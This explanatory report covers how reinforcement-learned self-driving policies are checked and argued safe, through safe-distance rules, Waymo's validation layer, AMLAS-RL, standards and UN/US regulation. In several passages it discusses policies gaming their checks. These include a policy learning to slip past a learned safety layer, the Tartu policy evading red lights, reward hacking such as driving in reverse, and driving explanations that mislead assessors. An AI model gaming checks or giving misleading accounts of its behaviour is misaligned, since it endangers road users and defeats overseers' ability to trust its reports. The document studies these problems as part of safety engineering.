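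The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst that the rules allow. The front car suddenly brakes at *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. (If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

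With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s², the required following distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. This is a two-second gap, close to what many driving instructors teach.

The proof only needs to check the gap at the start and when both cars have stopped, because under these assumptions the gap is smallest at one of those two moments. Whenever the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must respond within *ρ* and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Since it always starts with enough room, it can repeat this forever without hitting the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with KeYmaera X and carried the proof over to executable code. The rule doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions, so it can constrain an RL policy as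 easily as a hand-written planner.

The table shows what happens if the car keeps the 40.4 metres that the formula gives, but one of the assumptions is wrong:

| What is different | Gap the car would have needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45 m | 23 km/h |
| Own car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 59 m | 38 km/h |
| Own car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m | 41 km/h |
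| Front car stops dead, for example by hitting something | 65 m | 51 km/h |

A developer could choose values that cover all of these, but the car would then leave such a long gap that other drivers would keep moving into it. It would have to brake each time to restore the gap, which could annoy or surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. This is reasonable, because mathematics cannot determine how much delay the public should accept in return for protection against rare events.

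### When no safe action is left

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a busy highway with others in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car can't avoid a crash. A check that required absolute safety would forbid such positions, so the car could never drive on the road. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the rules would eliminate accidents only if every car followed them.

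Deciding who caused a crash isn't always simple either. Under RSS, blame depends on when the situation became dangerous and how each car responded afterwards. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that cars that receive information with different delays may disagree about when the danger began, and that it isn't obvious that such a moment always exists.

Shielding has a worse version of the problem. The proof in Alshiekh and colleagues' method has to hold only in a world that matches the simplified model. If another driver does something the model ruled out, the method therefore counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is logically correct, but a car with only the proven shield would lose its protection just as another driver started to drive dangerously.

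A real car needs a fallback for situations its safety proof doesn't cover. In those situations, the car may have to choose between bad options, such as braking hard in front of a lorry or swerving towards a kerb. A check that sorts actions into safe and unsafe can't help when all of them are unsafe. The car then depends on a simple default like full braking, or on the learned policy, which has had little training in emergencies unless the simulator included many.

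### Checks that rely on the same perception

All these checks rely on data about where other road users are. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, even a perfect check will approve a path through them. Smaller errors matter too. In the RSS example, overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s reduces the calculated safe distance from 40 to 35 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing subsystems detect every object. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure puts the upper limit for one subsystem at 3 failures per 100,000 hours. If two such subsystems failed independently, their failure probabilities would multiply, and both would fail in the same hour about once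 in a billion hours. But if 1% of one subsystem's failures also affected the other, perhaps because low sun or heavy spray impairs both, the joint rate would be about 300 times as high.

The same calculation applies to a policy and the component that checks it.

### Waymo's validation layer

The most important runtime check now in service is Waymo's, because its cars drive millions of miles a week with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says an independent, AI-based layer tests every trajectory the Driver proposes against hard physical limits and traffic law, using techniques that include RL and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

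Engineers could prove the physical part of the check by the methods above. For example, a formula like the one in RSS can use distances and speeds to determine whether a path leaves enough room to stop. But to apply a traffic law about closed lanes, the layer has to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane, and no formula defines that. Learning is probably the only practical way to make such judgements, but the learned part of the check then needs its own evidence, just as the policy does. Waymo's descriptions of the layer omit which part makes the final decision, what reward the layer was trained on, and how often it intervenes.

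Waymo also doesn't fully explain what it means by "independent". In its account of the foundation model, it says that the part that generates the car's trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The model describes the scene compactly, as objects, their attributes and a map of the road. According to Waymo, this description supports safety validation in the car, simulation, and the feedback that the Driver receives during RL. If the description leaves out a hazard, training may not penalise the Driver for ignoring it, and the onboard check may overlook it for the same reason. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer also has a separate view of the scene straight from the sensors.

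The road record suggests that the layer doesn't stop everything it might be expected to. Waymo described it in December 2025, and in 2026 its cars drove into floodwater and, repeatedly, into closed freeway lanes. In each case, the layer may have had no test for the hazard, it may have tested the path and passed it, or another part of the system may have overruled it. Waymo would know which. A missing test is an ordinary gap that engineers can fill, but if the Driver and the layer both wrongly accepted the path, that would be evidence of shared failure. The cars that carry the layer still have a very low crash rate, but that rate reflects the Driver and the layer working together on hazards they mostly handle well.

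RL can also weaken a check. If the Driver practises with the layer switched on, it may learn to propose risky paths that the layer accepts, much as the Tartu policy learned to drive round the end of a stop line. If the check is a proven formula, the policy can exploit only the formula's assumptions, but a learned check may have many small errors, and a long training run is an efficient way to find them. Training with the layer switched off avoids this, but the Driver then gets no practice at recovering after the layer intervenes.

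Waymo could measure the layer's reliability by collecting unsafe trajectories that the Driver had proposed and counting how many the layer blocked. If it blocked all of 300, the rule of three would put its miss rate for such trajectories at no more than 1%. The trajectories have to be the Driver's own mistakes because a path that an engineer has altered to hit a wall is easy to reject, whereas any component that has misread the scene in the same way as the Driver may fail to reject the Driver's worst proposals. Waymo would need a new collection after each retraining because the Driver would make different mistakes.

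A simpler safeguard would be a small component with no learned parts that uses raw lidar measurements to detect solid objects in the car's path and can block any movement towards them. It could prevent a collision even if every network in the car failed to recognise what was ahead. But it would have let the cars drive between the cones and into the roadworks, because the lane ahead of them was clear.

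## Writing the safety argument for a reinforcement-learned component

A safety case needs an argument for what the evidence about a car shows, and the usual form of that argument assumes that engineers wrote the software line by line. If a hand-written planner must wait behind a parked van until the road ahead is clear for 80 metres, an engineer can point to the code that enforces this requirement and to the tests of that code, a practice called traceability. A policy network has no such code, because all its parameters together determine how it behaves behind the van.

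*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper mismatch. Traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover much of what an AI system can do only after training it. The paper is mostly about generative AI, but the description also fits the Tartu policy, since the researchers discovered its trick for evading red lights only after training it.

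With RL, an engineer can still trace a requirement to a term in the reward function, to the training situations that exercise it and to test results. But these links are looser because, for example, a collision penalty influences every decision the policy makes, and whether it is large enough depends on all the other reward terms.

### What the standards add

The two older car standards cover different problems that can arise in a left turn across traffic. ISO 26262 covers a camera that breaks during the turn. ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers a camera that works as designed but can't pick out a motorcycle against low sun. It also covers a policy that works as trained but turns into too small a gap.

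ISO 21448 also defines two terms that safety cases use. An acceptance criterion sets how much risk is acceptable, for example fewer injuries per left turn than human drivers cause. A validation target is the value a company uses to argue that it has met the criterion, such as a number of simulated turns without a collision.

UL 4600 adds the requirement for a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, 2023) explains that the standard sets a minimum list of topics for the case but leaves its format and structure to the company.

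ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue for the absence of unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail specific methods, so a company has to work out for itself what the standard implies for a reward function.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, gives guidance on designing and testing Level 3 and Level 4 systems and on monitoring them after release. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, an exemption that would cover most of the robotaxis now on the road. ISO marked it for revision within eight months.

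### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety arguments for learned components. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. They designed AMLAS for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, which an assessor can inspect before training starts. But in reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data by acting, so a change to the reward function also changes the data it learns from.

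In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method into AMLAS-RL. Their example is a small simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

Stage 1 sets the safety requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches its goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions.
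- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it collides with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

Stage 2 translates these into requirements for the learned component. They stay the same here because the policy controls the whole vehicle. The team warns the RL engineers that SR2 and SR3 compete with the aim of reaching the goal, since the reward function will have to balance them against it.

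Stage 3 normally produces datasets, but in AMLAS-RL it produces three plans. Under the training plan, the simulator places every object at random and ends each attempt at the goal, at a collision or after 500 time steps. Under the test plan, the developers run 1,000 random missions. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who might otherwise build a policy just to pass its tests. The verification plan includes 250 missions that start within 0.3 metres of the obstacle.

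In stage 4, the developers train the policy and record their design choices, including the reward. The vehicle earns points for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In stage 5, the verification team ran its own missions. It also used 5,000 trials to estimate how often the vehicle moves from one kind of situation to another, and calculated overall probabilities from those estimates.

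| Measure | Required | Developers' test | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Calculated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle did not meet SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3. The hidden tests were useful because they revealed this failure after the developers' own results had looked acceptable.

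But the other results are also weaker than they look. With 1,000 missions, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% interval of about 57 to 63%, so the true rate could be below 60%. If the true rate were 60.4%, it would take roughly 40,000 missions to show that it is at least 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be due to chance, because it comes from only 250 missions.

SR2 limits the time each mission can spend in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average across missions. If half the missions spent no time in those zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5, but half of all missions would break the requirement.

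The paper's formulas for the calculated model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip, but a safety case needs a reviewer who would catch it.

Stage 6 tests the policy inside the complete system. The example does not fully reach this stage, but Imrie and colleagues say the team would log sequences of actions instead of single errors, because the decision that led to a crash may have come many steps earlier. The team would also look for reward hacking, such as a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse.

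The example is much simpler than city driving. Only the vehicle moves, its sensors report what kind of object they have detected, and the team assumes that the simulator is perfect. The collision limit is also very loose. A car that crashed on one in ten 5-kilometre trips would crash every 50 kilometres, about 10,000 times as often as an American driver. The example shows how to organise a safety argument, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone could complete one for a robotaxi.

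### Policies that keep learning, and policies that explain themselves

In an earlier argument from York, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) assumed that the system would keep learning while in use. They split the safety claim into four parts: the system's present configuration is safe, it can change its behaviour safely, it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. They left the evidence for each part to later work.

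Robotaxi companies update their policies through software releases, so the policies' behaviour usually changes only when a new version comes out. This makes the second part of the argument easier, because engineers can test the new version before anyone rides in a car that uses it. The fail-safe part is still difficult because stopping isn't always safe.

Bragg and Habli also point out that tight limits on what a system may try during training can prevent it from learning the safest action, a conflict that AMLAS-RL doesn't resolve. They suggest letting the system make its mistakes in simulation, as companies now do.

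The newest argument structures are for driving models that take instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two reusable templates, one for arguing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and another that it accepts safe ones. A dangerous instruction might be a passenger telling the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it, or to turn at a junction where turning would cause a crash. The paper applies the templates to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera.

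These templates address a hazard that AMLAS-RL leaves out, but they don't cover how the model learned. Yu and colleagues include accepting safe instructions as a goal partly because a car that refuses them would collect too many penalty points, but a benchmark's scoring rules are a poor basis for a safety requirement.

SimLingo also comments on its driving, which raises the question of whether a model's stated reasons can serve as evidence. Yu and colleagues list commentary as one of the system's functions but leave explainability to future work. A car might brake because of a shadow but output "slowing for a pedestrian", an explanation that would look reasonable to a passenger and mislead an assessor.

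Engineers could test such explanations by editing scenes in simulation. If the stated reason for braking was a pedestrian, and the car still brakes when the pedestrian is removed, the explanation was wrong. Thousands of varied edits would give an error rate for the explanations, and a safety case could then use them if it also reported that rate. Engineers would have to repeat the test after each round of RL, because a reward that scores only the driving does nothing to keep the explanations accurate, and one that scores how convincing they are could make them more misleading. Without such a test, the explanations can help engineers find faults, but they don't support a claim that the car is safe.

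### Working through a left turn

Consider a car turning left across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to protect it. The claim is that, within its operational design domain, the car makes these turns without unreasonable risk of a collision. One way to divide it up is as follows:

| Subclaim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles early and measures their speed accurately | Sensor logs checked against known positions, by vehicle type and weather | Few examples of motorcycles hidden behind other traffic |
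| The policy turns only into gaps that leave time to spare | Millions of simulated turns, some with speeding drivers | Covers only the behaviour that the simulator can produce |
| Real oncoming drivers respond to the turn as simulated ones do | Recordings of drivers' responses to the fleet's own turns | Covers only gaps that earlier releases accepted |
| A runtime check blocks dangerous turns before the car enters the oncoming lane | A proof about the gap, and a count of the policy's own bad turns that it blocked | May share the policy's perception errors |
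| The evidence applies to the current release | Repeated simulations and a gradual rollout | Little road data in the first weeks |

The subclaims depend on one another. Suppose the car needs 5 seconds to clear the oncoming lane and another vehicle is 97 metres away. At 50 km/h that vehicle arrives after 7 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2 seconds. At 70 km/h it arrives after 5 seconds, just as the car is leaving the lane. The same decision can therefore be safe or very dangerous depending on the other vehicle's speed, so the check needs an accurate measurement of that speed. The check also has to act early, because a car that brakes halfway through the turn ends up sideways across the oncoming lane.

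The subclaim about real drivers has the least support. If simulated drivers always slow down for a turning car, a policy trained by RL will learn to turn into gaps that are too small, because doing so saves time and carries no penalty. Even 50,000 simulated turns would not reveal the problem. The worry is realistic because copies of the Tartu policy avoided one another at give-way lines by following a convention that human drivers don't share.

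Fleet recordings are limited by how earlier releases drove. If those releases always waited for a 7-second gap, the recordings don't show how people react when a car turns into a 5-second gap. A company could limit the new policy to gaps that its recordings cover, or gradually allow shorter gaps with a safety driver on board. Either would support the safety argument better than more simulated turns.

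Waymo's low rate of injury crashes at intersections is somewhat reassuring, but it combines every kind of manoeuvre and all the software releases so far.

Waymo's published collision-avoidance tests don't fill the gap because, as Favarò and colleagues explain, they cover only situations in which another road user creates the danger and the Waymo has to react. A Waymo that misjudges a left turn creates the danger itself. Waymo has other criteria that cover this, but it hasn't published the results.

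### Waymo's method and release criteria

Waymo has published more about its safety argument than about the results. It describes its 2023 paper as "a methods paper, not a results paper". For each test method, Waymo's safety case contains a claim with two subclaims, that the standard for passing is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the car meets it. Waymo sets these out in a table with columns for the argument, the evidence, its limitations and the rejected alternatives.

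The first subclaim in this structure is useful because it requires a company to defend the standard as well as the score. Without it, a company could pass any test by setting a low enough standard.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release. One is predicted collision risk, which combines real and simulated crashes into an expected rate per million miles that Waymo compares with a human benchmark. Another covers situations that could cause severe injuries, including ones the car might create, so it should apply to the left turn. Others cover traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Some concern process, such as whether engineers have completed hazard analyses and dealt with known problems on time.

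The people who run each test method report their results to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as capping the fleet's mileage, excluding dense fog or starting with a few cars. No criterion outranks the others, though Waymo says single events have blocked releases.

Waymo can't yet combine all the risks into one number, so the final decision depends on judgement. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build this kind of safety case.

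The criteria would apply equally well to a car with no learned parts. This is sensible up to a point, because a pedestrian's safety depends on how the car drives, not how it learned to drive. But it means no published criterion covers the reward function or whether the policy has learned to exploit the simulator. The 2025 paper leaves design practices outside its scope, so Waymo may examine these questions elsewhere.

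Waymo's tests may also be less separate from training than AMLAS-RL recommends, because Waymo uses its Critic both in the RL loop and to verify fixes to the Driver. A set of tests kept entirely out of training would solve this. Waymo may well have one, but its published accounts don't describe it.

The school-bus fault is a useful test of the whole process. Waymo published its criteria, including the one on traffic law, in May 2025 and released the faulty software in August, presumably after it had met them. Waymo's monitoring identified the fault in October, so the process worked better after the release than before it.

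### What the auditors checked

In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims and choosing evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They found that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and guidance from an industry consortium. A second audit covered the remote staff who respond to queries from the cars and included a site visit of several days. Waymo (2024) had earlier reported that TÜV SÜD reviewed its work with emergency services.

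These audits are evidence that Waymo follows a serious process, but they don't show that the conclusion of its safety case is true. The remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin came about two months after the announcement. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but auditing the training of remote staff doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

Waymo's actual safety case remains confidential. In 2023 a spokesperson said companies typically share such documents with regulators because they contain "sensitive and business-critical information", according to The Verge Today. The 2025 paper also leaves out the numerical targets. Outsiders can therefore judge whether Waymo is evaluating the right things, but not whether its results are good enough.

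### Objections to safety cases

A safety case can do harm if it makes people confident in a dangerous machine. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan, and the official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and amounted to a paperwork exercise. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, takes this criticism seriously, although he works on safety cases himself and co-wrote AMLAS-RL. The inquiry also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, so its findings support doing safety cases properly at least as much as abandoning them.

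Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, argued in a mailing-list post that confirmation bias had led to incorrect conclusions in most of the published ones she had seen (Leveson, 2014). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An RL team can easily do this, because it can run a billion simulated miles and report only the tests that went well.

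The usual response is to make looking for flaws part of writing the safety case. Hawkins asks authors to look for challenges to each level of the argument before writing the next, then submit the case to independent review. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that authors record defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and how they resolved each one. For the left turn, one defeater would be that oncoming drivers brake later in the rain than the simulator assumes.

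Waymo follows some of this advice. The people who write its safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias, but they all work for Waymo. Its table of counter-arguments has a column for explaining why each one was rejected, which makes it awkward to record one that the writers couldn't answer. An outside reviewer who had access to the evidence and was asked to refute the argument would be a stronger safeguard.

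Another objection is that most safety cases don't state how confident anybody should be. Putting a number on confidence is easy but can mislead. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for cars, gives the example of rough guesses like "about 60%" producing an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five subclaims about the left turn. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 77%. It could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap.

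Rough numbers can still help decide where to focus effort. If the assessor is only 60% sure about how real drivers respond, the overall figure falls to 49%. Raising confidence in that subclaim to 90% brings the overall figure to 73%, while raising any of the others from 95% to 99% adds about two points. Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate such figures only after checking that the argument is logically sound, which seems right, because a precise probability can't make up for a missing step in the argument.

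Critics also complain that companies write the argument after they have made the decision. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that this isn't true of all safety cases, but it does happen. In 2023, when Waymo was already running a driverless service, it described its formal safety case as under development, though it had used the underlying tests for years. Imrie and colleagues mention a safety case for the RL component of a small Quanser vehicle in which AMLAS was applied only after the component existed. Late arguments are a particular problem for RL. If writing the argument reveals that the collision penalty is too small, fixing it means retraining the policy and repeating most of the tests.

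Even an argument written in time can become outdated, so Lee and colleagues propose linking its claims to live measurements. Bragg and Habli similarly want leading indicators, which give warning before an accident. For the left turn, a company could count how often oncoming drivers brake hard because a robotaxi has turned in front of them.

Suppose the simulator predicts this once in 10,000 turns, and the company puts a new release on a twentieth of a large fleet, which makes 40,000 such turns a week. The company should see about 16 cases in four weeks. If it saw 32, chance would be a poor explanation, and the subclaim about real drivers would probably be wrong. The company would know this before anybody was hurt, provided it had decided beforehand how many cases would make it withdraw the release.

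## What regulators require and how safe is safe enough

No federal law in the United States requires a company to write a safety case before it puts a driverless car on the road. Many other countries are moving towards making one compulsory. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules that make the safety case the main thing a manufacturer must produce. The rules leave manufacturers much freedom to decide what counts as safe enough, and don't settle how to deal with learned driving policies.

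### The UN rules

The forum adopted two sets of rules because countries check new cars in different ways. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's guide to the draft, explains that EU countries use type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can work with either system, while UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles. Under these rules, a manufacturer needs:

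- a safety case arguing that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain;
- a safety management system that covers the car's whole life, with internal and independent audits;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads;
- evidence that its simulators are credible;
- a way to monitor the cars after release and report safety problems to the authorities.

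Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no fleet could meet literally over hundreds of millions of miles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring.

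This approach suits reinforcement learning in one respect. If regulators instead published a fixed set of test scenes, a company could train its policy on them until it passed, without making it safer elsewhere. But the approach relies heavily on the assessors. In the left-turn example, an assessor would have to suspect that the simulated drivers brake too readily and know what evidence to demand.

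Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would require manufacturers to find the root cause of any collision during road testing or the assessor's own tests. If the driving system contributed, they would have to show that they had dealt with the cause before approval. This rule would be hard to meet for a single large network, because retraining it and showing that the collision no longer happens in simulation doesn't establish why it happened.

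According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the reporting rules don't require a report when a car stops successfully but in an unsafe place. A case like the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane might therefore go unreported if nobody crashed. The drafting group has left the choice of stopping place for its next phase.

The European Commission has also tested measures that could give warning before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises its study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in which the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving. At that score, the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The study covered human drivers, so the measure would need checking again for a policy whose reward function includes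 following distance.

### Who has to follow them, and when

The global regulation doesn't bind any manufacturer directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying 1998 agreement should start a national process to adopt some or all of the regulation, or give written notice of why it can't. The United States supported the regulation, but NHTSA would have to write its own rule before American companies had to comply.

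Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in a separate 1958 agreement object. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. The regulation won't apply in countries that have objected or said they aren't ready to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the rules' entry into force about a month away, which was much too early for this regulation.

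### Learned policies and retraining

The British law firm Shoosmiths describes the UN regulation as technology-neutral, so the same safety standard applies to a hand-written planner and an RL policy. This is sensible for judging results but less helpful for deciding what evidence to require, because an RL policy can fail in ways that a hand-written planner usually doesn't, such as exploiting a gap in its reward.

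Regulators have known for years that retraining is a problem. In 2022 a representative of the carmakers' association OICA backed the view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs its own approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A draft UN resolution from 2023, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that software updates not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification.

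It is hard to decide which changes are significant. A round of RL might change every parameter of a network and barely affect its driving, or it might make the car dangerous at one kind of junction. The company can't tell which has happened from the size of the software change, so it has to compare how the old and new policies drive. Waymo's checks before release evidently missed the school-bus fault.

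In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, without having to approve each updated model again. This would let companies fix faults quickly. But an audit can't confirm that a particular release is safe, so the plan would work much better if companies also had to introduce each release gradually.

Japan wants the UN group to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems. In its October paper, it notes that it is difficult to see how such a system reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour, and find the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end AI and system updates among the topics for the next phase. That phase has until January 2029 to produce draft amendments, and companies will probably have replaced their current driving policies many times by then.

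Another item on that list is whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. A supplier such as Momenta could then submit its evidence once for several carmakers. Britain's paper on the idea warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that doesn't know the reward function of the policy it buys can't check how much risk that policy accepts.

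### Self-certification in the United States

American safety standards mostly cover a car's equipment. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard to allow cars without pedals, but said that whether brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario" was a separate question. A car could therefore meet the standard even if its driving policy braked far too late.

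The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would start to fill this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would bar manufacturers from selling a driverless car without a safety case. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to write this requirement into a safety standard, which would require a safety case for every version of the driving system. The manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the engineering methods, the hazard analyses and the acceptance criteria it had chosen. It would also have to explain how the car responds to school buses and emergency staff, and how it obeys traffic law.

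But the manufacturer would certify its own case, and NHTSA would see it only on request. Several of the parts most useful for a retrained policy would be optional, including the safety management system, the procedures for checking software changes, and monitoring after release. The bill also doesn't define a version, so it's unclear whether each retrained policy would need its own safety case. The requirement would be much weaker if a company could treat a year of retraining as one version.

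The bill doesn't mention reward functions. NHTSA could argue that they are part of the "engineering methodology" a company must describe, and the agency would be wise to say so in the standard. A separate part of the bill would make companies report their mileage every quarter, which would help in calculating the missing crash rates, but they wouldn't have to split the miles by software version.

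The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reported that members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. The committee later passed a wider vehicle bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, without any major provisions on driverless vehicles, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

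A proposal for driverless trucks got further in May, when another House committee voted 62–2 for a highway bill that would require truck makers to certify a safety case of their own. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reports that the full House never voted on this bill either. Congress is expected to extend the existing highway law and leave the rest to the next Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce them.

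NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. The update may cover safety cases and roadworks, among other topics. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave.

Supporters of self-certification have a reasonable argument against requiring a fixed test. Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) that nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard or how to test it. If a regulator picked a bad test now, it could delay safer cars for years. This argument doesn't rule out approval by an authority, which could judge a safety case without a fixed test.

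The main advantage of approval is that somebody outside the company examines the evidence before the public is exposed. Tesla's Cybercab shows how the American system works instead. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a strongly critical article, reports that Tesla didn't go through the exemption process that Zoox had used for its own unconventional robotaxi. NHTSA opened its investigation after the cars were in service.

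### Britain, the EU and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to authorise a vehicle as self-driving in addition to type approval, and a named company takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The Act makes it an offence for that company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which is a useful protection when so much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. A similar rule could have mattered in the case of Cruise's incomplete first reports to NHTSA.

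The Act followed a joint review by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. Their scheme included a safety case, a statement of how the vehicle would affect different groups of people, and a comparison of automated and conventional driving after release. The government has consulted on the detailed safety principles and plans to use the UN regulation for type approval.

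The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. China helped lead the work on the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative said in January 2026 that China's national regulation was based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Pony.ai and its Chinese competitors will therefore probably face similar demands for a safety case in China, but have less freedom in how they meet them.

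### One crash record, several thresholds

These laws don't all use the same standard of safety. The UN regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. Britain's Act also uses the careful and competent driver as a standard, but aims for better road safety overall too. The American truck bill would require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a human-driven one. The SELF DRIVE Act refers to "the need for motor vehicle safety", which existing American law defines as protection against unreasonable risk.

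Whether a car is acceptable can depend on the safety standard chosen. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a city and has 220 injury crashes, 60 of which injure a pedestrian or cyclist. Over the same distance, average human drivers would have 400 injury crashes, 40 of which would injure a pedestrian or cyclist. Suppose also that careful drivers crash half as often as average. The fleet carries no passengers for half of its miles. It is at fault in 12 of its crashes, all because it drove into lanes closed for roadworks.

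| Threshold | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 220 injury crashes against 400 | Pass |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | 220 against 200 | Fail |
| Positive risk balance, counting only the human driving it replaced | 220 against 200 | Fail |
| No added risk for pedestrians and cyclists | 60 against 40 | Fail |
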